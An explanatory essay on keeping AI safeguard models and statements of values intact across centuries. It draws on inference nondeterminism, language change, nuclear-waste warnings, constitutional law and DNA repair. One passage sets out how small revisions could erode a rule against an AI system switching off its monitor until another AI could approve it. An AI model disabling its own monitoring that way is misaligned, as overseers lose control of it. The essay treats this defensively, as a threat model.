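To use an AI model's weights, a custodian needs a description of the calculation and the table that turns text into numbers, both of which are short. A program of about 700 lines, written in 2023, can run some of Meta's published language models.

Getting the same answers every time is harder. Some of the variation is deliberate, because many systems choose each word partly at random. But answers can vary even if the operator turns this off and the system always takes the word with the highest score. Chips round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add them can change the result. The chips that run AI models often keep only about three digits at each step:

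```
(100 + 0.4) + 0.4  =  100 + 0.4  =  100
100 + (0.4 + 0.4)  =  100 + 0.8  =  101
```

Different chips and numerical libraries (ready-made code for arithmetic) add numbers in different orders, which can change how the result is rounded. They may also disagree about the last digit of functions such as e^x, which the usual standard for computer arithmetic does not fix. If a language model gives two words almost the same score, the rounding determines which one it picks, and every later word depends on that choice.

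In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, asked one model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. They always took the highest-scoring token (a word or part of a word), yet got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The main cause was that the server handled requests in groups, and the size of the group affected the order in which it added numbers. When the team fixed the order, all 1,000 answers were the same, but generating them took at least 60% longer.

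Two custodians of a safeguard model could therefore hold identical weights, with matching checksums, and get opposite verdicts on a borderline action. This also complicates the advice to run safeguard code on two machines and allow an action only if both approve. Two healthy machines with different chips would sometimes give different verdicts, and the operators would have to work out whether the cause was a faulty chip or ordinary rounding.

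Engineers can avoid the problem by using whole numbers, which give the same sum in any order, or by publishing a simple reference program that fixes every step. The reference program would be slow. A model with a trillion weights needs roughly two trillion operations per token, which would take over half an hour at a billion operations a second. A safeguard model with a billion weights would take two seconds per token, which is too slow for live use but fast enough to settle a dispute.

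Converting a model's weights brings back the problem of format migration. Operators often round the weights to save memory or suit a newer chip. The rounded model usually behaves much like the original, but it will decide some borderline cases differently. If the custodian keeps only the rounded copy and a successor rounds it again for newer chips, these differences can build up even though each version still matches its own checksum.

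## Whether the meaning of a stored statement of values survives

Suppose the example page also contains the line "The system must not harm people." A custodian keeps every letter intact for 1,000 years, and software can still display the line. Readers in 3026 still have to decide what counts as harm and who counts as a person, and they may not use those words as the drafters did.

The meanings of "harm" and "persons" have already shifted. The psychologist Nick Haslam argued in 2016 that, in recent decades, his field had stretched its terms for harm, such as "abuse", "bullying" and "trauma", to cover milder behaviour and new kinds of case. In 1928 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that women were not "qualified persons" who could sit in the Senate, because nobody would have read the words that way when they became law in 1867. A year later the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest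 court of appeal, ruled that they were, although the wording of the law had not changed.

### How fast words change

Around 1950 the American linguist Morris Swadesh drew up lists of basic meanings, such as "water", "two" and "dog", and counted how many kept the same word over known stretches of history. For a list of 100 meanings, he estimated that about 86% kept their word after a thousand years, and he proposed that all languages replace core words at roughly the same rate. Knut Bergsland and Hans Vogt tested the idea in 1962 on languages with well-dated records. Icelandic had replaced only about 4% of its core words in a thousand years, while literary Norwegian, which also descends from Old Norse, had replaced about 20%.

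Later researchers estimated a separate rate of word replacement for each meaning. Pagel, Atkinson and Meade (2007), in *Frequency of word-use predicts rates of lexical evolution throughout Indo-European history*, studied 200 meanings across the language family that includes English, Russian and Hindi. They found that people replace common words more slowly than rare ones, and that frequency of use accounted for about half the variation in rates. But *The role of frequency of use in lexical change* found only a weak link between frequency and change within a single line of descent. It scored how much 1,147 words had changed between Latin and Spanish, and 1,231 between classical and modern Greek.

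Pagel (2025), in *Correction*, gives an average of 0.0002 replacements per word per year for the Indo-European languages. The share of core words that survives t years is then

```
share kept  =  e^(−0.0002 × t)
```

If the page of rules used 100 core words, this is how many would still be the everyday word for the same thing:

| Rate of replacement | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
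| Icelandic | 96 | 66 |
| Swadesh's constant | 86 | 22 |
| Indo-European average | 82 | 14 |
| Literary Norwegian | 80 | 11 |
| Austronesian average (Malay, Hawaiian and relatives) | 70 | 3 |

The averages slightly underestimate survival over the longer period, because some words last far longer than others. If rates vary among words as widely as Pagel reports, about 20 of the 100 would survive 10,000 years at the Indo-European average. A few may last longer still. *Darwinian perspectives on the evolution of human languages* describes about 20 words that seem to have related forms in several language families. The list that Pagel and others published in 2013 includes "not", on which the rule about the monitor depends. Many linguists doubt that list. According to *On the antiquity of language*, most of them think that nobody can reconstruct languages more than about 10,000 years back.

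Counts of this kind show when people adopt a new word for a thing, but not what happens to the old word. *Linguistic evidence supports date for Homeric epics* explains that English speakers once called any dog a *hund*. They now say "dog", and use "hound" mainly for hunting dogs and certain breeds. A modern reader who recognised the word would think that a law from the year 900 against harming a *hund* protected wolfhounds but not poodles.

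Words that have changed meaning are more dangerous than words that have fallen out of use, because readers look up a word they don't know but have no reason to look up one that seems familiar. The United States Constitution requires the federal government to protect the states against "domestic Violence", by which its drafters meant riots and uprisings, but a modern reader could take it to mean abuse in the home. Such a misreading can go unnoticed, like silent data corruption, but a checksum can't detect it because the stored text hasn't changed.

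Computers can detect some of these shifts. In 2016 William Hamilton, Jure Leskovec and Dan Jurafsky took books printed since 1800 and, for each decade, represented each word by a list of numbers computed from the words that appear near it. When they compared the lists across decades, common words seemed to change meaning more slowly, and words with several senses more quickly. A year later Haim Dubossarsky and colleagues shuffled the texts among the decades to remove any real change, and found that much of the effect remained. These general patterns are therefore doubtful, though the method still works on particular words. *History LLMs*, by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, describes a project that used a similar approach to track how British scientists moved between biological, analytical and social senses of "race".

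Scholars can often recover an old sense of a word if enough other writing survives to show how people used it. About three million words of Old English survive, and specialists have worked out most of the vocabulary from them. Our own time will leave far more writing if somebody preserves it. An institution that cares about its page of rules should therefore keep a large sample of ordinary writing from the same years, not just a glossary, because the words in a glossary's definitions can also change meaning.

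### Warning people 10,000 years ahead

The most sustained attempt to convey a meaning to people in the far future is the effort to warn them about nuclear waste, some of which stays dangerous for tens of thousands of years. In the early 1980s the United States Department of Energy asked the Human Interference Task Force how to stop people from digging into buried waste during the next 10,000 years. According to the table above, an Indo-European language would keep about one in seven of its core words over that time.

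One member, the linguist Thomas Sebeok, thought that no single message could last so long. He proposed a relay, in which each message would include a request that its readers rewrite it in their own language for people about three generations ahead. To keep the relay going, he suggested an "atomic priesthood", a self-renewing group that would pass on the warning through ritual and legend. The relay would preserve meaning much as media migration preserves bits, and both stop working when nobody does the next step. A priesthood might also come to care more about its rituals than about the waste.

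*Expert Judgment on Markers to Deter Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (Trauth, Hora and Guzowski, 1993), a study for Sandia National Laboratories, collected advice from two expert teams on how to warn people who might drill into a waste site in New Mexico after it had been forgotten. The teams recommended messages in layers. The simplest would convey only that people had built something there, the next would add that it was dangerous, and the fullest would explain the waste in detail. The text would appear in several languages, with blank space for later ones. One team also sketched a field of giant stone thorns, meant to feel threatening to people who could not read any of the text.

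Wordless messages have problems too. The three-bladed radiation symbol dates only from 1946 and means nothing to people who haven't learned it. To a viewer who reads from right to left, three pictures of a man touching a barrel, falling ill and dying would seem to show the barrel curing him. A frightening monument may also attract treasure hunters, as the pyramids did.

The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency worked on the question from 2011 to 2018. Its final report, *Preservation of Records, Knowledge and Memory Across Generations* (2019), concluded that no single method would be enough and recommended many overlapping ones, including national archives, markers, local museums, international agreements, and a short summary file in a standard format that many institutions would hold. It also gave more weight than the earlier American studies to keeping people involved for as long as possible. The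 reasoning resembles the case for diverse copies, because a stone marker may survive a war that destroys an archive, and villagers may remember what the marker is for.

Nobody can test whether a statement's meaning will survive for 10,000 years, and the closest evidence covers much shorter periods. After a tsunami in 1933, the Japanese village of Aneyoshi put up a stone telling people not to build below it. They obeyed, and the 2011 tsunami stopped short of the houses. Elsewhere on that coast, people built in places that older stones had warned against.

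The meaning of a nuclear warning is also easy to preserve, because the warning has one instruction and anyone who understands the danger has a reason to obey. A rule against harming people has to be applied to borderline cases, and some of its readers will want it to mean something else.

### Scriptures and constitutions

Indian priests have passed on the Rigveda, a collection of Sanskrit hymns about 3,000 years old, mostly by memory. To guard against mistakes, students also learn to recite the words in rearranged orders. In one of them, three words become

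```
1 2   2 1   1 2 3   3 2 1   1 2 3
```

and the pattern then starts again from the second word. A student who changed a word would have to change it in the same way at every repetition. This works much like an error-correcting code, and the wording has survived with remarkable accuracy. The meaning did less well. By about the fifth century BCE the scholar Yaska was compiling explanations of obscure words in the hymns, and he reported the view of another scholar, Kautsa, that the hymns had no meaning at all.

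A text can stay readable while its interpreters change what it requires. Jewish scribes copied the Hebrew Bible with great care, and the line "an eye for an eye" in Exodus has not changed. But the rabbis whose debates make up the Talmud took it to mean that the attacker must pay compensation.

The same dispute occurs in American law. The Eighth Amendment has banned "cruel and unusual punishments" since 1791. In 1790, the first Congress had set a penalty of up to 39 lashes for theft. If the ban covers only what people thought cruel in 1791, it permits flogging. In 1958 the Supreme Court said that the amendment must draw its meaning from "evolving standards of decency", which would probably rule out flogging.

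Originalists hold that judges should apply the meaning a provision had when it became law. Their best argument is that a judge who can update "cruel" can update any word, so the text no longer limits anyone. They add that citizens who dislike an old rule can amend it. Supporters of a living constitution reply that amendment is too hard to be a real remedy, and that drafters chose general words because they knew they could not foresee every case. Some originalists accept that a fixed meaning can have new applications, so a punishment may turn out to be cruel although nobody in 1791 thought so.

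Fixing a text's meaning at one date also requires readers to find out what it meant then. *What Is Original Public Meaning?* (Rappaport, 2024) notes that originalists seriously disagree about what the term covers and that many judges may not know this. Historians such as Gienapp, in *Against Constitutional Originalism*, have attacked the whole approach. According to *Sketching a History of "History" in Originalism* (Gelles, 2026), their complaint is that originalists read a present-day understanding of the words back into the founding era. These disputes concern a text that is only 235 years old, in a language its readers still speak, and readers can consult the drafters' letters and debates.

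Some judges and scholars now suggest asking a language model what legal words ordinarily mean, hoping for a more objective answer. Pruss and Allen reply that this only exposes the discretionary decisions the task requires. Someone still has to choose the model and phrase the question, and either choice can change the answer.

### Storing the interpreter

Nobody can ask the drafters of the Eighth Amendment what they would think of a new punishment. *AGI and Lock-in*, which argues for preserving values without bit errors, proposes to solve this problem by storing minds that people can question. These would be either whole-brain emulations, which are detailed computer copies of particular human brains, or AI systems built for the purpose. Before storage, such an AI system would spend a long time learning the founders' concepts and discussing with them how to treat a wide variety of borderline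 cases.

When a hard case arose, the institution would start a fresh copy of this judge, so that earlier copies' experiences could not have changed its values. The judge would still need to learn the facts, and how someone presents them can affect the verdict. Finnveden and his co-authors therefore suggest starting many copies, giving each the evidence in a different order, and letting them compare conclusions. Suppose the order of the evidence leads one copy in five to the wrong verdict. If the copies err independently, a majority of nine will be wrong only about 2% of the time. But copies of one AI system share every misunderstanding its makers left in it, so all nine will make the errors those misunderstandings cause.

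They also propose a test for drift. A judge that has not studied the new case reads an accurate summary of how the better-informed judge reached its verdict. If the first judge is sure that the second has broken a rule it never wanted broken, the institution should suspect that the second judge's values have changed. If the judges cannot agree, a cautious institution can choose an option that is clearly not disastrous, even if it is not the best one.

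An AI judge preserves the meaning of a statement of values better than a longer text does, because it can respond to questions that nobody wrote down. The quality of its answers depends on how well it learned the founders' concepts and whether it runs the same way on later hardware as it did on the first. Rounding errors in AI models make the second condition difficult to meet.

### Models trained on old books

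Researchers have built something similar for the past by training language models only on texts from before a certain date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller one, TypewriterLM, trained on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913.

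Keeping later knowledge out of the models was difficult. Talkie had learned some details of the Second World War. TypewriterLM had learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, which its makers traced to a series of reports on American minerals. The library had dated the whole series by its first volume, from 1882, so later volumes got into the training text. Luo and colleagues warn that later social values would be much harder to spot than later facts. An institution that stored its interpreter today would have this problem only if its successors had to retrain or repair the interpreter with newer text.

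Even clean old text doesn't fix a word's meaning at one date. Luo and colleagues asked TypewriterLM, a language model trained on two centuries of books, to define words whose meanings changed during the Industrial Revolution. It gave a newer sense for "train" (cars drawn by a locomotive) but older senses for "coach" (a vehicle drawn by two horses) and "matches" (the act of matching). Luo and colleagues present these answers as a first exploration, since a different question might bring out a different sense.

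Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, tested how well models can write as someone from the past. They took 866 questions from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930, and asked each model to answer as a particular kind of writer from that time. The hardest questions required a short passage in the right voice, scored on a scale where genuine answers from the period averaged 90. On these, the best modern model scored 71.7 and the chat version of Talkie scored 32.9.

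The modern models knew more and reasoned better, but they exaggerated, filling nineteenth-century dialogue with "thee" and "thou" and making women too pious. An institution that relied on a clever future AI to impersonate its founders might therefore get a caricature of them. Talkie did best on a different test, which measured how much probability each model assigned to genuine answers compared with false ones. Underwood and colleagues thought no model was good enough yet for serious research.

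A question about the past can also have several genuine answers. In one test question, the model has to explain how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. In 1882 a government commission gave him the main credit, and in 1922 an Indian nationalist historian gave it to Indians. The makers of a value specification will disagree in the same way, and someone has to decide whose understanding the interpreter learns.

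These models are weak evidence against a purpose-built judge, because their training text is small and full of scanning errors, and nobody from 1913 could correct the models. Living founders could do much better by ruling on several thousand difficult cases, using most of them to teach the interpreter, and keeping the rest secret. Later custodians could check the interpreter against these rulings it had never seen. If it agreed with all of them, the rule of three would give an upper limit on how often it would disagree with the founders in similar cases.

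### Cases the makers never saw

Some cases in 3026 will be unlike any that the writers of a statement of values knew. In 1928 the United States Supreme Court had to decide whether tapping a telephone line was a "search" under the Fourth Amendment, which was written before the telephone was invented. The Court ruled that it was not, because the police had not entered the house. In 1967 it ruled the other way. Both sides could claim to be faithful to the text, because a search had originally involved both entering a place and learning a secret, and wiretapping let the police learn the secret without entering.

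A stored judge would face the same difficulty if it had to decide whether deleting a copy of a human mind harms a person. Its makers learned the word "person" in a world where each living body had one mind, so their rulings give no clear answer. The judge may allow the deletion if the staff describe the copy as a recording, but forbid it if they describe it as a patient without a body. Giving copies of the judge different descriptions would reveal the disagreement but not resolve it. Finnveden and his co-authors acknowledge that goals rest on other concepts, and that it is unclear what happens to a goal when those concepts shift. They note that an institution frightened enough of this could stop investigating new technology and philosophy, preserving its values by keeping such questions from arising.

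Teaching the judge about the new world changes the judge too. Underwood and colleagues draw on the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who described historical understanding as a "fusion of horizons" between past and present. They argue that a model of the past has to lose some of its purity before it can talk to people today. Levine and colleagues had a small version of this problem when they trained Talkie to converse. They used a modern AI system to grade its answers, and after training, an early version wrote in the numbered lists of the modern web.

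A fluent interpreter may also persuade people even if it is inaccurate. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people talk to a model and then predict how it would judge morally contested situations. Those who talked to Talkie became less inclined to think that people in the past were more moral than those who talked to a current model did. The researchers stress, however, that such a conversation does not establish what people of the period believed.

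### Freezing or revising a value specification

Companies that write value specifications now revise them often. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. In a version from late 2025, OpenAI said the document "will be continuously updated". In October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and cut much of the detailed style advice. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

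The case for freezing such a document rests on how small changes add up. The rule about the monitor might go through these versions:

```
1  The system must not switch off its monitor.
2  The system must not switch off its monitor without approval.
3  ... without approval from an authorised reviewer.
4  ... from an authorised reviewer, who may be an AI system.
```

Each change to the rule has a plausible reason, such as repairs or a shortage of staff, and each reviewer compares the new text only with the previous version. By the fourth version, the system could switch off its monitor if another AI system agreed. Companies also revise rules under pressure from competitors, and a frozen rule would give them an excuse to refuse. Requiring reviewers to compare every new version with the first would provide some of this protection without freezing the rule.

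One argument against preserving a statement of values unchanged is that its drafters may have been wrong. A statement that respectable people wrote in 1913 would have included views on women and race that few would now defend, and the values of 2026 probably contain errors that are just as hard for people now to see. The meanings of words also change, so keeping a rule the same may require changing its wording. For the law against harming a *hund* to keep protecting every dog, its custodians have to write "dog". As with file conversion, they should keep the original and translate from it each time.

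An institution could instead leave the words unchanged and rely on AI systems to follow their current meaning, but present models are poor at detecting change. *ChronoCulture* (2026) tested six models and found that they could often predict a country's attitudes at one date but did not reliably capture how those attitudes had changed. For example, Canadian opinion on abortion shifted markedly between 1999 and 2022, but one model gave similar predictions for both years. Simply projecting a trend forward is also unreliable. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) notes that national values have grown further apart over four decades of surveys, and that shifts can reverse.

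*AGI and Lock-in* suggests an intermediate arrangement in which an institution resists every change except those made through approved routes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Germany's constitution works somewhat like this. Parliament has amended it more than 60 times since 1949, but one clause forbids any amendment that would affect the principle of human dignity. Judges still have to decide what dignity requires. In 2006 the constitutional court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground, because the state would be treating the passengers as mere objects.

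## What genomes show about copying information for billions of years

Living things have copied DNA for more than three billion years, far longer than any institution has kept a record. In that time a small share of the sequence has barely changed, while most of it has changed beyond recognition, although cells copy both parts with the same machinery. Genomes are therefore only partial evidence that copying and repair are enough to preserve information indefinitely.

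A genome is all of an organism's DNA, which has two strands. Each of DNA's four letters pairs with a fixed partner on the other strand, A with T and C with G. A cell copies its DNA by separating the strands and building a new partner for each. DNA left in a bone breaks down within thousands of years, so sequences last longer than that only in lineages that keep reproducing.

### Three checks on every letter

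An enzyme called DNA polymerase builds the new strand one letter at a time. Its working site is shaped to fit a correct pair of letters, so a wrong letter fits badly and attaches more slowly. With this check alone, the enzyme makes about one error in every 10,000 to 100,000 letters (Bębenek and Ziuzia-Graczyk, 2018, *Fidelity of DNA replication*).

The second check is proofreading. While the enzyme stalls at a bad pair, the end of the new strand can come loose and move to another site a few nanometres away that cuts off the last letter. The strand then moves back and copying resumes. Proofreading lowers the error rate by a further factor of 100 to 1,000.

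In the third check, mismatch repair, proteins detect letters that do not pair properly after the polymerase has moved on. A mismatch shows that one strand is wrong but not which one, and a custodian with only two copies has the same problem. *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, solves it with chemical tags that only the old strand carries at first. The repair proteins cut the untagged strand and rewrite that stretch from the old one. *Escherichia coli Frameshift Mutation Rate Depends on the Chromosomal Context* reports a 20- to 1,000-fold gain in accuracy from mismatch repair. *Real-time monitoring of replication errors’ fate*, which tracked single errors in live bacteria, found that a repair typically takes less than a minute.

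A human cell has to copy 12.8 billion letters each time it divides. With the rates that *Selective Inhibition of DNA Polymerase Proofreading* uses, the errors left after each check are:

| Checks working | Error rate | Errors per cell division |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of letter only | 1 in 100,000 | 128,000 |
| With proofreading | 1 in 10 million | 1,280 |
| With mismatch repair too | 1 in 10 billion | about 1 |

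Biologists can measure what each check contributes by disabling it. They grow many separate lines of bacteria for thousands of generations, under conditions where natural selection has little effect, then sequence each line's whole genome. Jago, Green and colleagues (2026) pooled 32 such experiments in *Extended sequence context shapes mutational bias in Escherichia coli*. Without mismatch repair, *E. coli* mutated about 120 times as fast as normal, and without proofreading about 4,000 times as fast.

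Niccum and colleagues (2018), in *The Spectrum of Replication Errors in the Absence of Error Correction*, found that losing both proofreading and mismatch repair raised the mutation rate to about 6,000 times normal, only 1.5 times the rate from losing proofreading alone. Without proofreading, there are so many errors that they partly overwhelm mismatch repair. Multiplying the separate effects of losing each check would predict a 480,000-fold increase, overstating their joint protection by a factor of 80.

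### Repairing damage between copyings

Water, oxygen and radiation also damage DNA between rounds of copying. The second strand serves as a backup. If one strand reads CTCA, the other reads GAGT. Suppose the first C loses part of its structure and becomes U, a letter that DNA does not normally use. One enzyme recognises the U and removes it, and another fills the gap with C, the partner of the G opposite.

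Cells can repair a C that damage has turned into U because U is not a normal DNA letter. In some positions, cells attach a methyl group to the C, and the same damage then turns it into T, which is a normal letter. This leaves a T opposite a G, and it is harder for repair proteins to identify which of the two is wrong. Jago and colleagues list these positions among the places where *E. coli* mutates unusually often.

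In the laboratory, DNA damage causes fewer mutations than copying does. In *Determinants of spontaneous mutation in the bacterium Escherichia*, Lee, Popodi and colleagues (2015) studied strains that lacked the main repair pathways and found that only the loss of repair for oxidative damage raised the mutation rate much.

A break through both strands is harder to repair because neither strand still spans the gap, so the cell needs another copy of the chromosome. *Deinococcus radiodurans*, a bacterium that tolerates extreme dryness and radiation, carries several. A dose of 5,000 grays, about a thousand times what would kill a person, breaks its genome into hundreds of pieces. The bacterium reassembles complete chromosomes within three or four hours, with no measurable deaths, according to *Rising from the Ashes* (Cox, Keck and Battista, 2010).

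It can do this because radiation breaks each copy in different places. Two shredded copies of a rule show the principle:

```
copy 1   The system must | not switch off its monitor.
copy 2   The system | must not switch off | its monitor.
```

The middle piece of copy 2 spans the cut in copy 1, so it shows which pieces of copy 1 belong together. *Single Strand Annealing Plays a Major Role in RecA-Independent Recombination* describes how overlapping pieces in the bacterium serve as templates for extending one another until they join. The radiation hits all the copies at once, but the information survives because the radiation does not damage the same spot in every copy.

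*Structural Differences between the Genomes of Deinococcus radiodurans Strains from Different Laboratories* notes that mistakes seem to occur even in this repair when the number of breaks is extreme.

### How often the text changes

After error checking and repair, *E. coli* gains about one mutation per thousand generations in a genome of 4.6 million letter pairs, according to *Rate and molecular spectrum of spontaneous mutations in the bacterium Escherichia coli* (2012). That is 2.2 × 10^-10 per pair per generation. A long-running experiment with the same species gave a rate of 8.9 × 10^-11, according to BioNumbers, a database of biological measurements.

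Humans have a much higher mutation rate per generation. In *Long-read sequencing of families reveals increased germline and postzygotic mutation rates*, Noyes, Sui and colleagues (2026) compared 73 children with their parents and found about 95 new mutations in each child. The rate in the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm was 1.3 × 10^-8 per letter. In *Human de novo mutation rates from a four-generation pedigree reference*, Porubsky, Dashnow and colleagues (2025) found a similar rate in one large family, but counted 98 to 206 new mutations per child when they included the most repetitive stretches of DNA.

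Much of the gap in mutations per generation between bacteria and people comes from how many times the DNA is copied. A bacterial generation takes one copying, whereas the cells that lead to a 30-year-old father's sperm have divided about 400 times, and those that lead to an egg about 30 times. The average for the two parents is 215 divisions, which makes the human rate about 6 × 10^-11 mutations per DNA base per copying. This comparison is rough because some biologists now doubt that copying errors cause most human mutations.

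*The Rate and Spectrum of Spontaneous Mutations in Mycobacterium smegmatis* gives 10^-10 as the typical bacterial error rate per letter copied. Suppose a one-megabyte file of safeguard code were copied that accurately. At two bits per letter, its eight million bits make four million letters, so

```
errors per copying         =  4,000,000 × 10^-10  =  0.0004
copyings until an error    =  1 / 0.0004          =  2,500
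```

A bacterium that divides every 20 minutes would copy its genome 2,500 times in five weeks, while an archive that copied the file once a decade would take 25,000 years to make as many copies. At an average of one error per 2,500 copyings, the chance of a perfect file after 10,000 copyings is e^-4, or about 2%.

A majority vote among three such files would correct nearly all of these errors, but cells do not check their genomes against those of their neighbours, so each line of descent keeps whatever errors its own repairs miss.

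### How long a text can be

In 1971 the German chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurate copying must be for selection to preserve a text. Let u be the chance of an error per letter and L the number of letters. The share of copies without any error is (1 − u)^L, which is close to e^(−uL). Suppose a correct text leaves σ times as many copies as a faulty one. The correct version persists only if its advantage makes up for the copies it loses to errors:

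```
σ × e^(−uL)  >  1      which means      L  <  ln(σ) / u
```

This limit is called the error threshold. If a correct text leaves twice as many copies as a flawed one, σ is 2 and the threshold is ln(σ), or about 0.69 errors per copy. At an average of 0.5 errors per copy, 61% of copies are perfect, and the correct text survives because 2 × 0.61 is 1.2, which is more than 1. At an average of one error per copy, only 37% are perfect, so the product falls to 0.74 and the correct text eventually disappears.

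At the error rates in the table of checks, selection could maintain a genome of at most about 69,000 letters if copying relied only on the enzyme's initial choice of each letter, 6.9 million with proofreading, and 6.9 billion with mismatch repair as well. Without enzymes, the error rate might be one in a hundred, which would limit a genome to 69 letters, too few to encode an enzyme that would copy more accurately. How life got past this limit is an unsolved problem.

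Microbes now make far fewer copying errors than the limit allows. *Fidelity in Archaeal Information Processing* reports 0.003 to 0.004 errors per genome copied, compared with a predicted maximum of about one. Eigen's formula assumes that every error is equally harmful and that the population is unlimited, so the limit is approximate.

Small populations can lose a text even when the error rate is well below the threshold. The American geneticist Hermann Muller pointed out in 1964 that an organism that reproduces without sex passes on all its errors along with any new ones. If the individuals with the fewest errors happen to die without offspring, the population loses their version unless a rare mutation exactly reverses an old one. This process is called Muller's ratchet.

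How fast it turns depends on the size of the best group. In a population of N, with U harmful mutations per genome per generation, each of which cuts the number of offspring by a fraction s, that group has about N × e^(−U/s) members. For a million individuals and an s of 1%:

| Harmful mutations per genome per generation | Individuals with no harmful mutations |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | about 905,000 |
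| 0.1 | about 45 |
| 0.2 | practically none |

Chance will soon wipe out a group of 45. Sex stops the ratchet, because two parents with errors in different places can have a child with neither error. An archive that makes each copy from the latest one and discards the earlier ones also accumulates errors it can't undo. If it instead keeps several lines of copies and has some way to tell which parts of each are sound, it can combine the sound parts into a copy with fewer errors.

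### Why copying never became perfect

Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so in 1937 the American geneticist Alfred Sturtevant asked why selection had not reduced the mutation rate to zero. The leading answer, from the biologist Michael Lynch, is the drift barrier. A gene variant that makes copying more accurate helps its carriers only through the mutations it prevents. *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates* explains that in sexual species only about one generation's worth of those mutations counts, because most lie on other chromosomes and are soon inherited separately from the variant.

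Chance also makes some families larger than others, and it can outweigh an advantage this small. Selection can't reliably favour an advantage much below 1/(2N), where N is the effective population size (roughly, the size of an idealised population with the same amount of random fluctuation). For humans N is often put at around 10,000, so the cut-off is one in 20,000. Suppose a variant prevents one harmful mutation in every 500 births, and each such mutation would have reduced a person's number of offspring by 1%. The variant's advantage is then one in 50,000, which is too small for selection to favour reliably. In a microbe with an effective population of 100 million, the same advantage would be 4,000 times the cut-off.

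Mutation rates fit this pattern across very different organisms. Sung, Ackerman and colleagues (2016), in *Evolution of the Insertion-Deletion Mutation Rate Across the Tree of Life*, found that among 14 species, those with larger effective populations had lower rates of small insertions and deletions. de Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues (2026), in *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type*, are less sure that the barrier explains differences among mammals. They also describe a rival view, that the burden of greater accuracy outweighs its benefit. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* identifies that burden as the energy and time that proofreading and repair take.

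One experiment suggests that cells could copy more accurately than they do. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* reports that some bacteria without mismatch repair soon evolved lower mutation rates by other means. Because selection acts on the total error rate, better error correction at one step can let accuracy at another decline. Archives may face the same problem. If checksums catch every bad copy, staff have less reason to replace an unreliable tape drive, and they will depend on that drive when the checksums fail.

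The genes that repair DNA are part of the genome they protect, so they can mutate too. In an experiment that began in 1988, 12 populations of *E. coli* have evolved in the laboratory for tens of thousands of generations. By generation 50,000, six populations had defects in genes for DNA repair or for clearing away harmful molecules, which typically raised their mutation rates about a hundredfold, according to The LTEE, the experiment's website. These populations survived. A cell that mutates faster also acquires helpful mutations sooner, and the broken repair gene spreads along with them.

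### What has stayed the same

At 10^-10 errors per letter and a hundred divisions a year, the average letter in a bacterial lineage would have changed 35 times in 3.5 billion years, so accurate copying alone would have left nothing of the original sequence. Yet Noller, Donohue and Gutell (2022), in *The universally conserved nucleotides of the small subunit ribosomal RNAs*, found 140 positions in these RNAs that were identical in all 1,961 species they compared, including bacteria, plants and animals.

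These 140 positions belong to a molecule in the ribosome, the machine that builds proteins in every cell. Noller and colleagues infer that a change at any of them is "ultimately a lethal event" for the lineage that carries it. The other nine tenths of the molecule's roughly 1,500 positions have varied, so the ribosome's function has been preserved better than its sequence. For at least 50 of the 140 positions, there is still no obvious explanation of why they cannot change.

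Some longer stretches of DNA have stayed unchanged, though for less time. Bejerano, Pheasant and colleagues found 481 segments of more than 200 letters that are identical in humans, rats and mice (*Ultraconserved Elements in the Human Genome*, 2004). If about two thirds of the letters not under natural selection still match between humans and mice, the chance that 200 in a row would match by luck is about one in 10^35.

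*The mystery of extreme non-coding conservation* reports that new mutations appear in such regions about as often as elsewhere, and that most evidence points to selection removing them rather than to a lower mutation rate. But *Nucleotide Composition of Ultra-Conserved Elements Shows Excess of GpC* reports more than 300 variants per person in a larger set of 4,271 conserved elements, and suggests that selection probably could not remove so many.

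Experiments have made the puzzle harder. *Deletion of Ultraconserved Elements Yields Viable Mice* showed that mice can live without some of these segments. According to *Extreme purifying selection against point mutations in the human genome*, most of those tested still worked after substantial mutation, and selection on them is only modest. Modest selection may be enough to preserve them over a long time. By the standard formula, one early estimate of its strength that the paper cites implies that changes would spread through the species at least 30 times more slowly than neutral ones. Selection this weak would be hard to detect in a few generations of laboratory mice. *Non-Random Association of Ultraconserved Genomic Elements (UCE) with Human Genes* still called the question unresolved in August 2026.

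Natural selection doesn't protect most of the human genome from change. Only about 5% has changed less than it would have without selection, according to a comparison with the mouse genome in *Genome-Wide Identification of Human Functional DNA Using a Neutral Indel Model*. If a child's 95 new mutations fall evenly across the genome, about five land in that 5%. Cells copy the rest just as carefully, but changes there accumulate because they make no difference to survival.

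A gene can also lose the protection of natural selection. Our ancestors lost the ability to make vitamin C about 60 million years ago, probably because their food supplied so much of it that individuals with a broken gene did as well as those with a working one. Human cells still copy the broken gene when they divide.

### How selection differs from a checksum

Selection and checksums both get rid of bad copies, but by different standards. A checksum rejects any change, even a useful or harmless one, provided somebody compares each copy with a value computed from the original. Without that comparison, every error in a digital file would stay, as in unselected DNA. Selection has no original to compare with. It keeps whatever reproduces well in present conditions, so it can preserve a function while most of the DNA letters change, and it stops preserving anything organisms no longer need.

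Custodians have some advantages over evolution. They can preserve a rule that nobody has used for a century, and they can find a fault before it does damage. Selection acts against a broken gene only when its carriers die or leave fewer offspring. If custodians tested safeguard code only by running it, and replaced it only after it failed, they too would find faults only after those faults did damage.

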